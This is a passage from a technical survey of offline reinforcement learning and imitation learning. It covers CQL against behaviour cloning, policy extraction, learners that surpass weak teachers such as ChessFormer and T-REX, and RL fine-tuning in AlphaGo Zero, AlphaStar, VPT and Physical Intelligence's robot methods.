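In a larger maze, no method succeeded much more than 5% of the time. Across all 11 datasets, including that maze with its two kinds of starting position, untuned CQL did worse than cloning on nine, and tuned CQL did better than cloning on eight. Tuned CQL's clear gains were on scripted data. On the human data, it differed from cloning by at most about seven points, which is within the variation between training runs.

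Kumar and colleagues then tested their claim that noisy data can be better than expert data. They added noise to the drawer scripts, which lowered the scripts' success rate to less than half, and recorded another 5,000 episodes per task. CQL trained on these episodes succeeded in 92.4%, 90.3% and 85.7% of attempts, in the order of the table, whereas the clones of the flawless script succeeded in 33.2%, 17.4% and 14.5%. This is the strongest simulator result in favour of offline reinforcement learning when both methods get the same number of recordings. But the clones were easy to beat, since they usually failed even after training on 5,000 perfect demonstrations, and the comparison didn't include a clone with memory.

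In seven Atari games, the expert data were a million decisions from the end of an agent's training. Tuned CQL beat cloning in five of the games. With half the expert data replaced by random samples from early in training, CQL still beat a clone trained only on expert data in five games. CQL scored 158 to the clone's 41 in Asterix, where higher is better, but 89 to the clone's 121 in Q\*bert, on the same scale.

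All of these tests had accurate rewards. For the hand tasks, Kumar and colleagues set the reward to 1 whenever the simulator registered success. On a real robot, a person or a sensor would have to provide the reward and would sometimes get it wrong. Those errors would affect CQL but not the clone.

### How tuning changes the ranking

Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running it in the simulator:

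1. Train with the usual settings and track the average Q-value of the learned network.
2. If the average keeps falling, treat this as overfitting. Switch off 40% of the Q-network's units at random during training, and use the first version saved after the Q-values peak.
3. If the average rises and levels off, treat this as underfitting, and add a term to the loss that lets the network use more of its capacity.

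The human hand data required step 2, and the maze and Atari data required step 3. The evaluation favored the clones, because the researchers ran them in the simulator during training and reported the best version.

Clones also need tuning. On the hand tasks, the usual type of policy network overfitted so badly that it did worse than random actions. The clones in the table above used a different output distribution and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A researcher who tuned only one of the two methods could have reported a large advantage for that method.

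The robomimic results were just as sensitive. Reducing CQL's learning rate by a factor of ten lowered its success on the skilled cube data from 92.7% to 21.3%. Adding the speed of the robot's hand to the inputs of the clone with memory lowered its success on the skilled hammer task from 71.3% to 8.7%, a larger gap than most of those between methods.

Tuning may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, since robomimic's version of CQL had neither of the corrections in steps 2 and 3. But Mandlekar and colleagues used the simulator to pick CQL's best saved version, and it still failed on most of the human data. The two studies also had no tasks in common. It is still unknown whether the corrected CQL would match a clone with memory on robomimic's data.

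Choosing among saved versions of a policy matters most when trial runs are limited. In one robomimic test, the best version of a cloned policy placed the nut in 80.7% of attempts, while the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out demonstrations did so in 2.7%. Simulator scores for the best version therefore depend on many trial runs, which may not be possible on a real robot. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov in which cloning was the better choice when only a few trial runs were available.

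In D4RL, Fu and colleagues set aside some tasks in each domain for tuning and others for the final scores. This prevents researchers from fitting their settings to the test tasks, but they still need a simulator of a similar task for tuning.

### From values to actions

Even accurate Q-values don't guarantee a good policy, because the program still has to turn them into actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this step separately. They trained a Q-network, then derived a policy from it by weighted cloning (as in IQL), by maximizing Q-values with a cloning penalty (as in TD3+BC), or by sampling actions from a clone and taking the one with the highest Q-value (as in BCQ).

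The amounts of data used to learn the values and the policy were varied independently. Each method was tuned separately for each task, and scores were averaged over all data amounts and eight training runs. "One-step" values in the table are those of the behaviour policy, without any search for better actions.

| Task | Values | Weighted cloning | Value climbing | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
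| Running (HalfCheetah body) | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Running (HalfCheetah body) | One-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | One-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Value climbing roughly matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On the running task, the choice of extraction method mattered more than the choice of values, which supports the claim that extraction is often the bottleneck. The maze, which requires stitching, was an exception. One-step values scored zero there with every extraction method, as the theory of repeated improvement suggests.

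Park and colleagues also found that many policies were already close to optimal in the recorded states but failed in new ones, which is the same distribution shift that affects cloned policies. They recommend collecting data that cover more states, even if the recorded behaviour is worse, or using the Q-values to keep updating the policy while it runs.

### Choosing among a clone's proposals

The later benchmark *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tests extraction on harder tasks. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets, and the learner has to reach whatever goal it is given. The recordings contain no rewards, and the tasks test stitching, long routes and unpredictable environments.

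In August 2026, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reported results on 30 of its tasks, five in each of six environments. They trained a clone and a Q-network separately, and used the Q-values to choose among the clone's proposed actions. The success rates, in percent, are:

| Environment | Cloning | IQL | Clone's proposals, IQL values | Clone's proposals, ordinary Q-learning |
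|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| Medium maze, humanoid | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Scene with several objects | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 |
| Average | 14 | 48 | 68 | 62 |

Cloning does badly here partly because the recordings show general behaviour rather than demonstrations of the tested goals. The improvement clearly comes from using Q-values to choose between proposed actions. On the two-cube tasks, picking at random from 32 proposals gave 6.7% success, while picking the better of two by Q-value gave 69.3%. Success peaked at 77.1% with four proposals and fell to 62.4% with 32, because more proposals mean more chances to pick an action whose value is overestimated. The number of proposals therefore has to be tuned through trial runs,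 though changing it doesn't require retraining.

Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping the clone's training separate from the values, but in their control experiment most of it seems to come from choosing among several proposed actions. Ordinary IQL solved the button puzzle 32.0% of the time. Letting it propose four actions and pick the one with the highest Q-value raised this to 71.6%, and the separately trained clone reached 78.2% with 16 proposals. The 6.6-point difference between the last two results is smaller than the variation between training runs.

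### One large step or several small ones

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, September 2026) replaced the single policy in TD3+BC with a chain of up to four. The cloning penalty ties the first policy to the data and each later policy to the one before it. Only the last policy acts. The policies share the total weight on the Q-values equally.

They tested this on nine of D4RL's walking and running datasets, with four training runs for each setting, and reported scores for the final version instead of the best. When α, the weight on the Q-values, was 3 or below, TD3+BC averaged 66.6 and a chain of four averaged 69.1. For total weights between 3 and 20, TD3+BC averaged 41.9 and the chain averaged 79.9. A chain thus allows a much wider range of settings, which is useful when nobody can test them in the environment.

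Much of this gain seems to come from the first policy in the chain, which uses only a quarter of the total weight and supplies the actions that train the Q-network. In the range from 3 to 20, the last policy scored about nine points more than the first, so the first averaged about 71, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC. Tying each later policy to the first one instead of to its predecessor made little difference on average.

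The benefit was also less consistent when the values came from IQL. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, Choi and colleagues found that at one setting, a single round of weighted cloning scored well but performance collapsed with longer chains.

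## Experiments in which imitators outperformed their teachers

Offline reinforcement learning needs recorded rewards to improve on its data. In several experiments, learners outperformed the people or programs they learned from without receiving the task's reward, though some used rankings of the demonstrations. The reason for the gain and its possible size vary between experiments.

### Chess programs trained on weak players

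Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions about low temperature with ChessFormer, a 50-million-parameter network that plays chess by predicting the next character in a written list of moves. Their data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three versions, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. They never gave the network the rules, a picture of the board or any evaluation of the moves.

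Each version played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program that can be set to play badly. A version lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the versions capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These two surpassed their best teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The version capped at 1500 did not surpass its own.

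To find the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the weakest version. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.80% to 39.95%. The program chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Much of the gain came from a few positions, in some of which the chance of winning rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

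Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third version failed because its data were less diverse. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one who makes random mistakes. To check this, they measured how varied players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that variety fell as the rating cap rose. However, these positions come mostly from openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once. Three rating caps are also too few to separate the effect of diversity from other causes.

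Alternatively, all three versions may have reached the limit of what such a small network can do without seeing the board. *Mixture of Masters*, a later study by Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), makes this less likely. They trained the three ChessFormers further on the games of individual grandmasters. The resulting programs were only slightly stronger as the original rating cap rose from 1000 to 1500. Programs built from a network of the same size that another researcher had trained on games without a rating cap were much stronger.

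### Drawing on the right teacher

Abreu and colleagues use the term *skill denoising* for the effect in ChessFormer, *skill selection* for drawing on whichever teachers know the subject, and *skill generalisation* for combining facts from different teachers.

To test selection, they divided their simulated teachers' fictional facts into 5,000 fields. Each teacher knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. If a teacher's accuracy in a field was s, it wrote down each fact in that field with probability

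α × s + (1 − α)

When α = 1, a teacher who knows nothing about a field writes nothing about it. When α = 0.8, that teacher writes 20% of the facts, all of them wrong, while a perfect specialist writes every fact. The imitator's accuracy rose with α, and with enough teachers it was nearly perfect even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts. The teachers' errors were again independent, so voting may account for part of this gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selection would overcome a misconception that most teachers share.

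Generalisation was harder. To reach 34% accuracy on questions that combined two teachers' facts, the model needed 80,000 training examples of other two-step questions, and its accuracy fell steadily with fewer examples. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%. Writing out the intermediate step helped far more, but Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step then needs only one teacher's knowledge.

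Frisoni and colleagues applied selection to chess by training separate copies of one network on the games of ten grandmasters and joining the five strongest copies. A router chooses which copies to use for each move. The combined program beat both the individual copies and networks trained on pooled games. But the individual copies scored only about 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's weakest setting, far below grandmaster level. The result favours selecting teachers over pooling them, but it doesn't show a program outperforming its teachers.

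### Estimating each teacher's skill

A learner can also estimate how good each teacher is, provided it knows who made each recording. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all teachers follow the same ideal policy π\* with some probability ρ and otherwise choose at random among the A possible actions:

probability of action a = ρ × π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/A

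The skill ρ differs between teachers and can vary with the situation. Training adjusts π\* and all the skill estimates together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The learner then follows π\*.

Suppose there are four actions and π\* always takes the best one. A teacher with ρ = 0.8 takes it 85% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.2 takes it 40% of the time. An ordinary clone of the two takes it 62.5% of the time, while a learner that recovers π\* takes it every time. But the data may not determine π\* uniquely, because a skilled teacher of one policy can produce the same demonstrations as a less skilled teacher of another. Beliaev and colleagues proved that their method recovers π\* only under further conditions on how skills in different situations are related.

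They tested it on three small grid-world tasks in a row. Each of three simulated teachers had mastered one task. In the other two, the teacher acted well with probability β and otherwise at random. The average rewards were:

| β | Average teacher | Best teacher | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
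| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learner beat the best teacher only when the teachers were poor outside their own task. When the teachers were good, it performed slightly worse than them. The test also favored the method because the teachers' errors were random, which is an assumption of the formula.

The results on human data are more modest. Beliaev and colleagues used the robomimic demonstrations of placing a nut on a rod. Averaged across seven combinations of operators, their method succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a clone with memory. When trained on all the operators' data, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. Neither outperformed the operators, whose recorded attempts all succeeded.

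### Learning a reward from rankings

T-REX, the method that Brown and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, tries to infer what the teachers were aiming for. It needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and it works as follows:

1. Draw two demonstrations and cut a short clip from each.
2. Use a neural network to assign a reward to every state, and add up the rewards in each clip to get totals R₁ (worse demonstration) and R₂ (better demonstration).
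3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss −log[ exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) ].
4. After many such comparisons, train a policy by reinforcement learning on the network's reward.

The fraction in step 3 is the predicted probability that the second clip is better. If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 3, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31 when the second clip is in fact better. If the network swaps the two totals, the loss is 1.31.

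A reward learned from ranked demonstrations can favour behaviour that none of them contains. If three demonstrations move a simulated robot forward by one, two and three metres, a reward for forward speed fits that ranking, and it is higher still for a robot that covers ten metres. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, the best of one set of poor demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, and T-REX covered 46.9. The learned movement looked like a faster version of the demonstrators' crawl. In a better set, the best demonstration covered 89.9 and T-REX covered 143.4, compared with 199.1 for an agent trained on the true reward.

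In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, so T-REX received some information about reward. They also tried rankings based on online workers' comparisons of demonstration videos. In the locomotion tasks, they ranked demonstrations by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. On one set of Hopper demonstrations, this time-based ranking raised the distance from 3.7 to 10.7.

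D-REX, from the second paper by Brown and colleagues, creates its own ranking by cloning the demonstrations, running the clone with increasing amounts of random action, and ranking the noisier attempts lower. Features that become rarer as the noise increases receive a higher reward. The method requires a clone that is much better than random. A mistake the teacher makes every time, such as a habitual detour, would also become rarer with noise, so the learned reward could favour it.

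The teachers in the following Atari results were partly trained reinforcement learning agents. The two methods used different demonstrations. Each score is the best of three training runs, so both methods look somewhat better than they typically are.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
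| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 14 | −10 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games when the demonstrations were ranked by score, and in five when people ranked them. D-REX beat its best demonstration in six of seven games, and also on Hopper and HalfCheetah. When T-REX learned from human novices, it scored 6,869 in Q\*bert, compared with 875 for the best demonstration. It scored 1,092 compared with 470 in Space Invaders, and 20,000 compared with 4,210 in Video Pinball.

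Many of these teachers were very weak. Brown and colleagues report that demonstrations in an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues scored 38 times higher on average than their own. The best Seaquest demonstration in that study scored 101,120, so T-REX was still far below a good player after the rise from 600 to 747.

### When extrapolation fails

Rankings of demonstrations quickly rule out wrong rewards. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining possibilities, so seven comparisons eliminate about 99%. But several of the remaining rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well and still differ in how they score better behaviour.

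In Pong, better demonstrations lasted longer, so T-REX seems to have learned to prefer long games that neither side won or lost decisively. On the four-legged Ant, the learned reward tracked the true one poorly, and T-REX covered a distance of only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

T-REX also failed in games where the player must navigate a maze while pursuing several goals. It scored nothing in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where the best demonstrations scored 13,235 and 2,600. In Ms Pacman it scored 551, less than half the best human novice's 1,360. Poor rankings also caused failures. The workers' rankings of Enduro were right for only 59% of pairs, and the resulting policy scored almost nothing. In tests on Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

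A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX's large score in the same game came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The biggest gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that either method learned the goal.

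### A robot arm with fewer restrictions than its operator

People sometimes demonstrate a task badly because of the equipment. An operator who steers a robot arm with a joystick may have to switch modes to move it along different axes, which breaks one smooth movement into several slow ones. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm from such demonstrations. It finished its task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than an arm trained to copy them. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports 12 seconds, against 100 for imitation, for picking up and placing an object.

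The method ignores the operator's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A state that the operator reached k steps before finishing gets a value of δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. The reward for a step is the increase in this value. On its own, this reward discourages shortcuts, because training assigns a value of zero to states outside the demonstrations.

To reward shortcuts, the program finds states in the arm's own attempts where the value estimate is reliable. It runs the value network several times with random units switched off and treats a state as reliable if the estimates vary no more than they do for demonstrated states. It then fills in the values between two reliable states. Suppose the operator took 60 steps to move between two states, the first 80 steps from the goal and the second 20, and the arm finds a diagonal route that takes ten. Each of the arm's steps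 then counts as six of the operator's. With δ = 0.95, the values at the two ends are 0.017 and 0.358. The state halfway along the shortcut counts as 50 steps from the goal, so its value is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077.

Without discounting, the rewards on any route to the goal add up to the same total. The discount factor makes the faster route better because its rewards arrive sooner.

The gain comes from removing a restriction, and the operator still has to choose the right goal. The method also requires practice and a task in which the state alone shows how far the arm has progressed. The reported speed-up is relative to a clone, which may be slightly slower than the operator, as the connector clones were.

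### Rewarding novelty

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added two exploration bonuses to an adversarial imitation reward. The first rewards the agent more when a model trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state poorly, so it favours situations unlike the teacher's. The second rewards the agent more for states far from others it visited recently.

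The teacher was a reinforcement learning agent, and the learner saw only a tenth of what the teacher did before losing its first life. The average scores over ten training runs were:

| Game | Teacher | Imitation reward only | Both bonuses, no imitation reward | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
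| Q\*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 16,526 | 25,361 |

The full method averaged 5.33 times the teacher's score, and Q\*bert alone accounted for more than a third of that average. Results varied greatly between runs. In Star Gunner, for example, the standard deviation of 38,557 was larger than the average score.

Most of the gain came from exploration. Without the imitation reward, the learner still beat the teacher in five of six games and averaged 4.71 times the teacher's score. In that version, the demonstrations only defined what counted as unfamiliar. Seeking novelty works in many Atari games because a player who survives and advances keeps reaching new scenes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task in which seeking novelty also earns reward. A robot arm given the same bonuses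 might earn them by dropping a plug in new ways. Their improvements on simulated robots were smaller than those on Atari games.

### Which gains could continue

Denoising works only once, because a second program trained on the moves of a low-temperature ChessFormer would be given almost the same move every time a position appeared. The training data would have no scattered errors left to remove, and any remaining error would be indistinguishable from a correct move. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

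Selection is also limited, because it can do no better than the best recorded teacher in each situation. When the task covers many fields, that limit can be far above what any one person can do. Generalisation can go further, since the number of possible pairs of facts grows with the square of the number of facts, but every combination still depends on facts that some teacher supplied. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their classification. Once the robot arm moves as fast as its motors and the task allow, better demonstrations of the same goal would not improve its performance further.

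The teachers' skill does not limit inferred rewards or exploration bonuses, so reinforcement learning can keep increasing either one after every error in the demonstrations is gone. Whether performance on the real task also keeps improving depends on how closely the substitute reward matches the true one in states that no teacher visited. The match was poor in the Pong and Ant failures. New comparisons of the learner's own attempts could correct the reward as behaviour improves. Brown and colleagues cite a method by Christiano and colleagues that collects such comparisons throughout training, which requires thousands of human judgements.

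## Game programs and robots before and after reinforcement learning

When a task provides a reward, a program can first imitate people and then improve by trial and error. Researchers have measured several game programs and robots after each stage, and the second stage usually brings a large gain. In most of these systems, human data still determine the behavior that trial and error starts from, and often limit how far the program can move away from it. The main exception is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all earlier Go programs without using any human games.

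### Go: predicting people better and playing worse

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the AI company DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, by imitation. The researchers trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss.

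One of AlphaGo's networks learned Go by imitating human moves, and a copy of it was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

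The full AlphaGo program also used a tree search, which follows promising moves several turns ahead. The search worked better when the imitation network suggested the moves, even though the reinforcement learning network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

Human games were less useful for teaching the program to judge who was winning. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and have the same result, so a network trained on them memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game that the reinforcement-trained network had played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234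 on new ones.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned as follows:

1. A network with random weights receives the board position. It returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it simulates 1,600 continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore.
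3. The network trains to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winner of each game.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

The move-prediction part of step 3 is a form of behaviour cloning in which the network learns to imitate the program's own search. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can keep learning from it, and each improvement in the network also improves the search.

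After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. To measure the effect of human data, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games and gave it the same kind of search. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Yet AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train, and it predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

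AlphaGo Zero therefore played less like people but evaluated their games better in at least one respect. It also learned some things in an unusual order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. It rediscovered several standard professional corner sequences and eventually favored previously unknown variations.

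A larger version trained for 40 days. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Human games in training? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start from | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (the 2016 program) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | 3,055 |

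AlphaGo Zero's large lead over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence against human data, because the two programs also had different network designs. When the researchers trained both designs on the same self-play games, each of two design changes added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89. This comparison is still imperfect, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed board features.

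Most physical machines also could not practice as much as AlphaGo Zero did. Each move in its three-day run took about 0.4 seconds. If an average game lasted 200 moves, playing the run's 4.9 million games one after another would take more than 12 years. DeepMind could finish in three days only by running many games at once.

### StarCraft and Minecraft: keeping the human policy in the loop

Go has simple rules, and every game ends with a winner. In the video game StarCraft II, a player has to build an economy and command an army in real time, and many possible actions achieve nothing useful. DeepMind's program for this game, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating recorded human games. In January 2019, DeepMind (2019) reported that imitation alone produced an agent that won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at roughly the level of a gold-level human player.

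Later that year, the researchers tested a new version on the game's public server at three stages of training. According to results quoted in The Register (2019), the agent trained only by imitation ranked in the top 16% of human players, an agent from midway through reinforcement learning in the top 0.5%, and the final agent in the top 0.15% on average. Their paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, places the final agent above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the three races.

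Reinforcement learning took place in a league of agents. The main agents learned to beat all the others, while agents called exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league. According to DeepMind's account of the final version, all the agents started from imitation. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) adds that exploiters could reset to the imitation agent whenever they added a copy of themselves to the league, then search for a new weakness from a competent starting point. The agents also incurred a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy, so the human games influenced them throughout training.

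Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) showed in *Video PreTraining* how much such a penalty can matter. Their agent, VPT, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The researchers wanted it to craft a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. They trained it in four steps:

1. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of play, including their key presses and mouse movements.
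2. A network learned from these recordings to infer the player's action from the images before and after it.
3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos with the actions it inferred, and the agent learned from them by behaviour cloning.
4. The agent practised with a reward for each new item on the way to the pickaxe. A KL penalty, which the researchers gradually weakened, kept it close to a frozen copy of the clone.

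An agent trained from random weights, without cloning, earned almost no reward. An agent that started from the clone but trained without the penalty stopped progressing after the first few items. The clone has some skill at smelting iron, for example, but smelting earns no reward until the agent has learned to find iron. Thousands of updates that reward chopping wood can erase the skill before then. The penalty preserves such skills until the agent can use them.

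With the penalty and extra cloning on the early game, the agent found diamonds in about 20% of ten-minute episodes and crafted the pickaxe in 2.5%. Human data gave the agent a starting point and skills that it was not yet being rewarded for using.

### RECAP: cloning with a label for good actions

Robots need the same help, and they have much less time to practise. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has found that a robot trained only on demonstrations can easily succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time and at human speed is very hard. To close this gap, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called RECAP and applied it to one of the company's robot foundation models.

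RECAP first trains a value network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. Each decision costs one point and failure costs many more, so for a successful attempt the value is minus the number of decisions still to come. The program then calculates the advantage of each recorded action:

advantage = rewards over the next few decisions + value afterwards − value before

If the network expects 100 more decisions before a movement that takes 50, and 40 after it, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10. The movement saved ten decisions. The training continues as follows:

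1. Label each recorded action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold, and "negative" otherwise.
2. Train the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input.
3. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one particular task, with every action labelled positive.
4. Let the robot attempt the task with "positive" as its input. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and may take over to correct mistakes. These corrections always count as positive.
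5. Retrain the value network and the policy on all the data for the task, starting from the general versions and not from the last round's. Then return to step 4.

The policy stays close to its data because every update is a form of imitation. Suppose that at some point in folding a shirt, 30% of the recorded grasps are quick, 60% are slow and 10% are fumbled. If the program labels all the quick grasps positive, a sixth of the slow ones and none of the fumbled ones, 40% of the grasps are positive. When asked for a positive action, the policy grasps quickly 75% of the time and slowly 25% of the time. An unrecorded grasp would have a probability of zero if the policy fitted the data exactly. The reference policy reflects everything recorded so far, by people and by earlier versions of the robot, and it shifts as better attempts accumulate.

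The value network estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, so each round improves on that behaviour only once. Further improvement requires more practice. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function would be better in theory, but they found the simpler estimate highly reliable.

In tests of RECAP, a two-armed robot folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after step 3. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot already folded T-shirts and shorts reliably after step 3, so practice mainly made it faster, raising throughput by 50% over two rounds. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

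The robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round of RECAP than before it, but about twice as many after the second. RECAP could also remove a specific mistake. The robot often folded one T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

### RL Token: small changes to the model's proposals

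RECAP retrains the whole model after each batch of attempts. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, wanted a robot to improve within hours, so they froze the large model and trained two much smaller networks. One, the actor, chooses movements, and the other, the critic, estimates their Q-values. The method has six steps:

1. People record 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of a task, and the large model trains on them.
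2. An additional network learns to compress the large model's internal activity into a single short list of numbers, the "RL token". A decoder checks that little is lost by reconstructing the activity from the token. Both the model and this network are then frozen.
3. The large model attempts the task on its own for a while, which gives the critic some initial data.
4. During practice, the large model proposes the next movements. The actor sees this proposal, the RL token and the positions of the arms, and then chooses ten actions, which take a fifth of a second.
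5. A person ends each attempt by marking it as a success or a failure, and can take control at any time.
6. The critic trains on all the stored attempts, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

The actor maximises

Q(s, a) − β × ‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the large model's proposal and β sets how strongly it holds the actor back. This is nearly the objective of TD3+BC, but with a fresh proposal from the imitation model in place of a recorded action. Because the actor adjusts one specific proposal, the squared error does not pull it towards the middle when people approach a socket from either side.

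The penalty could also lead the actor to simply copy the proposal, since copying avoids the penalty. To prevent this, the program hides the proposal from the actor in half of the training examples, so the actor has to learn to produce sensible movements without it.

Xu and colleagues used the method only for the hardest part of each task, which lasted 5 to 20 seconds, and left the rest to the large model. After 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data per task, the robot completed these parts up to three times as fast. The success rate for driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. On the easier tasks of plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable, the large model already succeeded most of the time, so the gain was in speed.

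With the Ethernet cable, half of the reinforcement learning policy's insertions were faster than any of the human operators' demonstrations. The imitation model tended to approach the port, back away, adjust and try again. After reinforcement learning, the robot moved straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid into place. This technique did not appear in the demonstrations.

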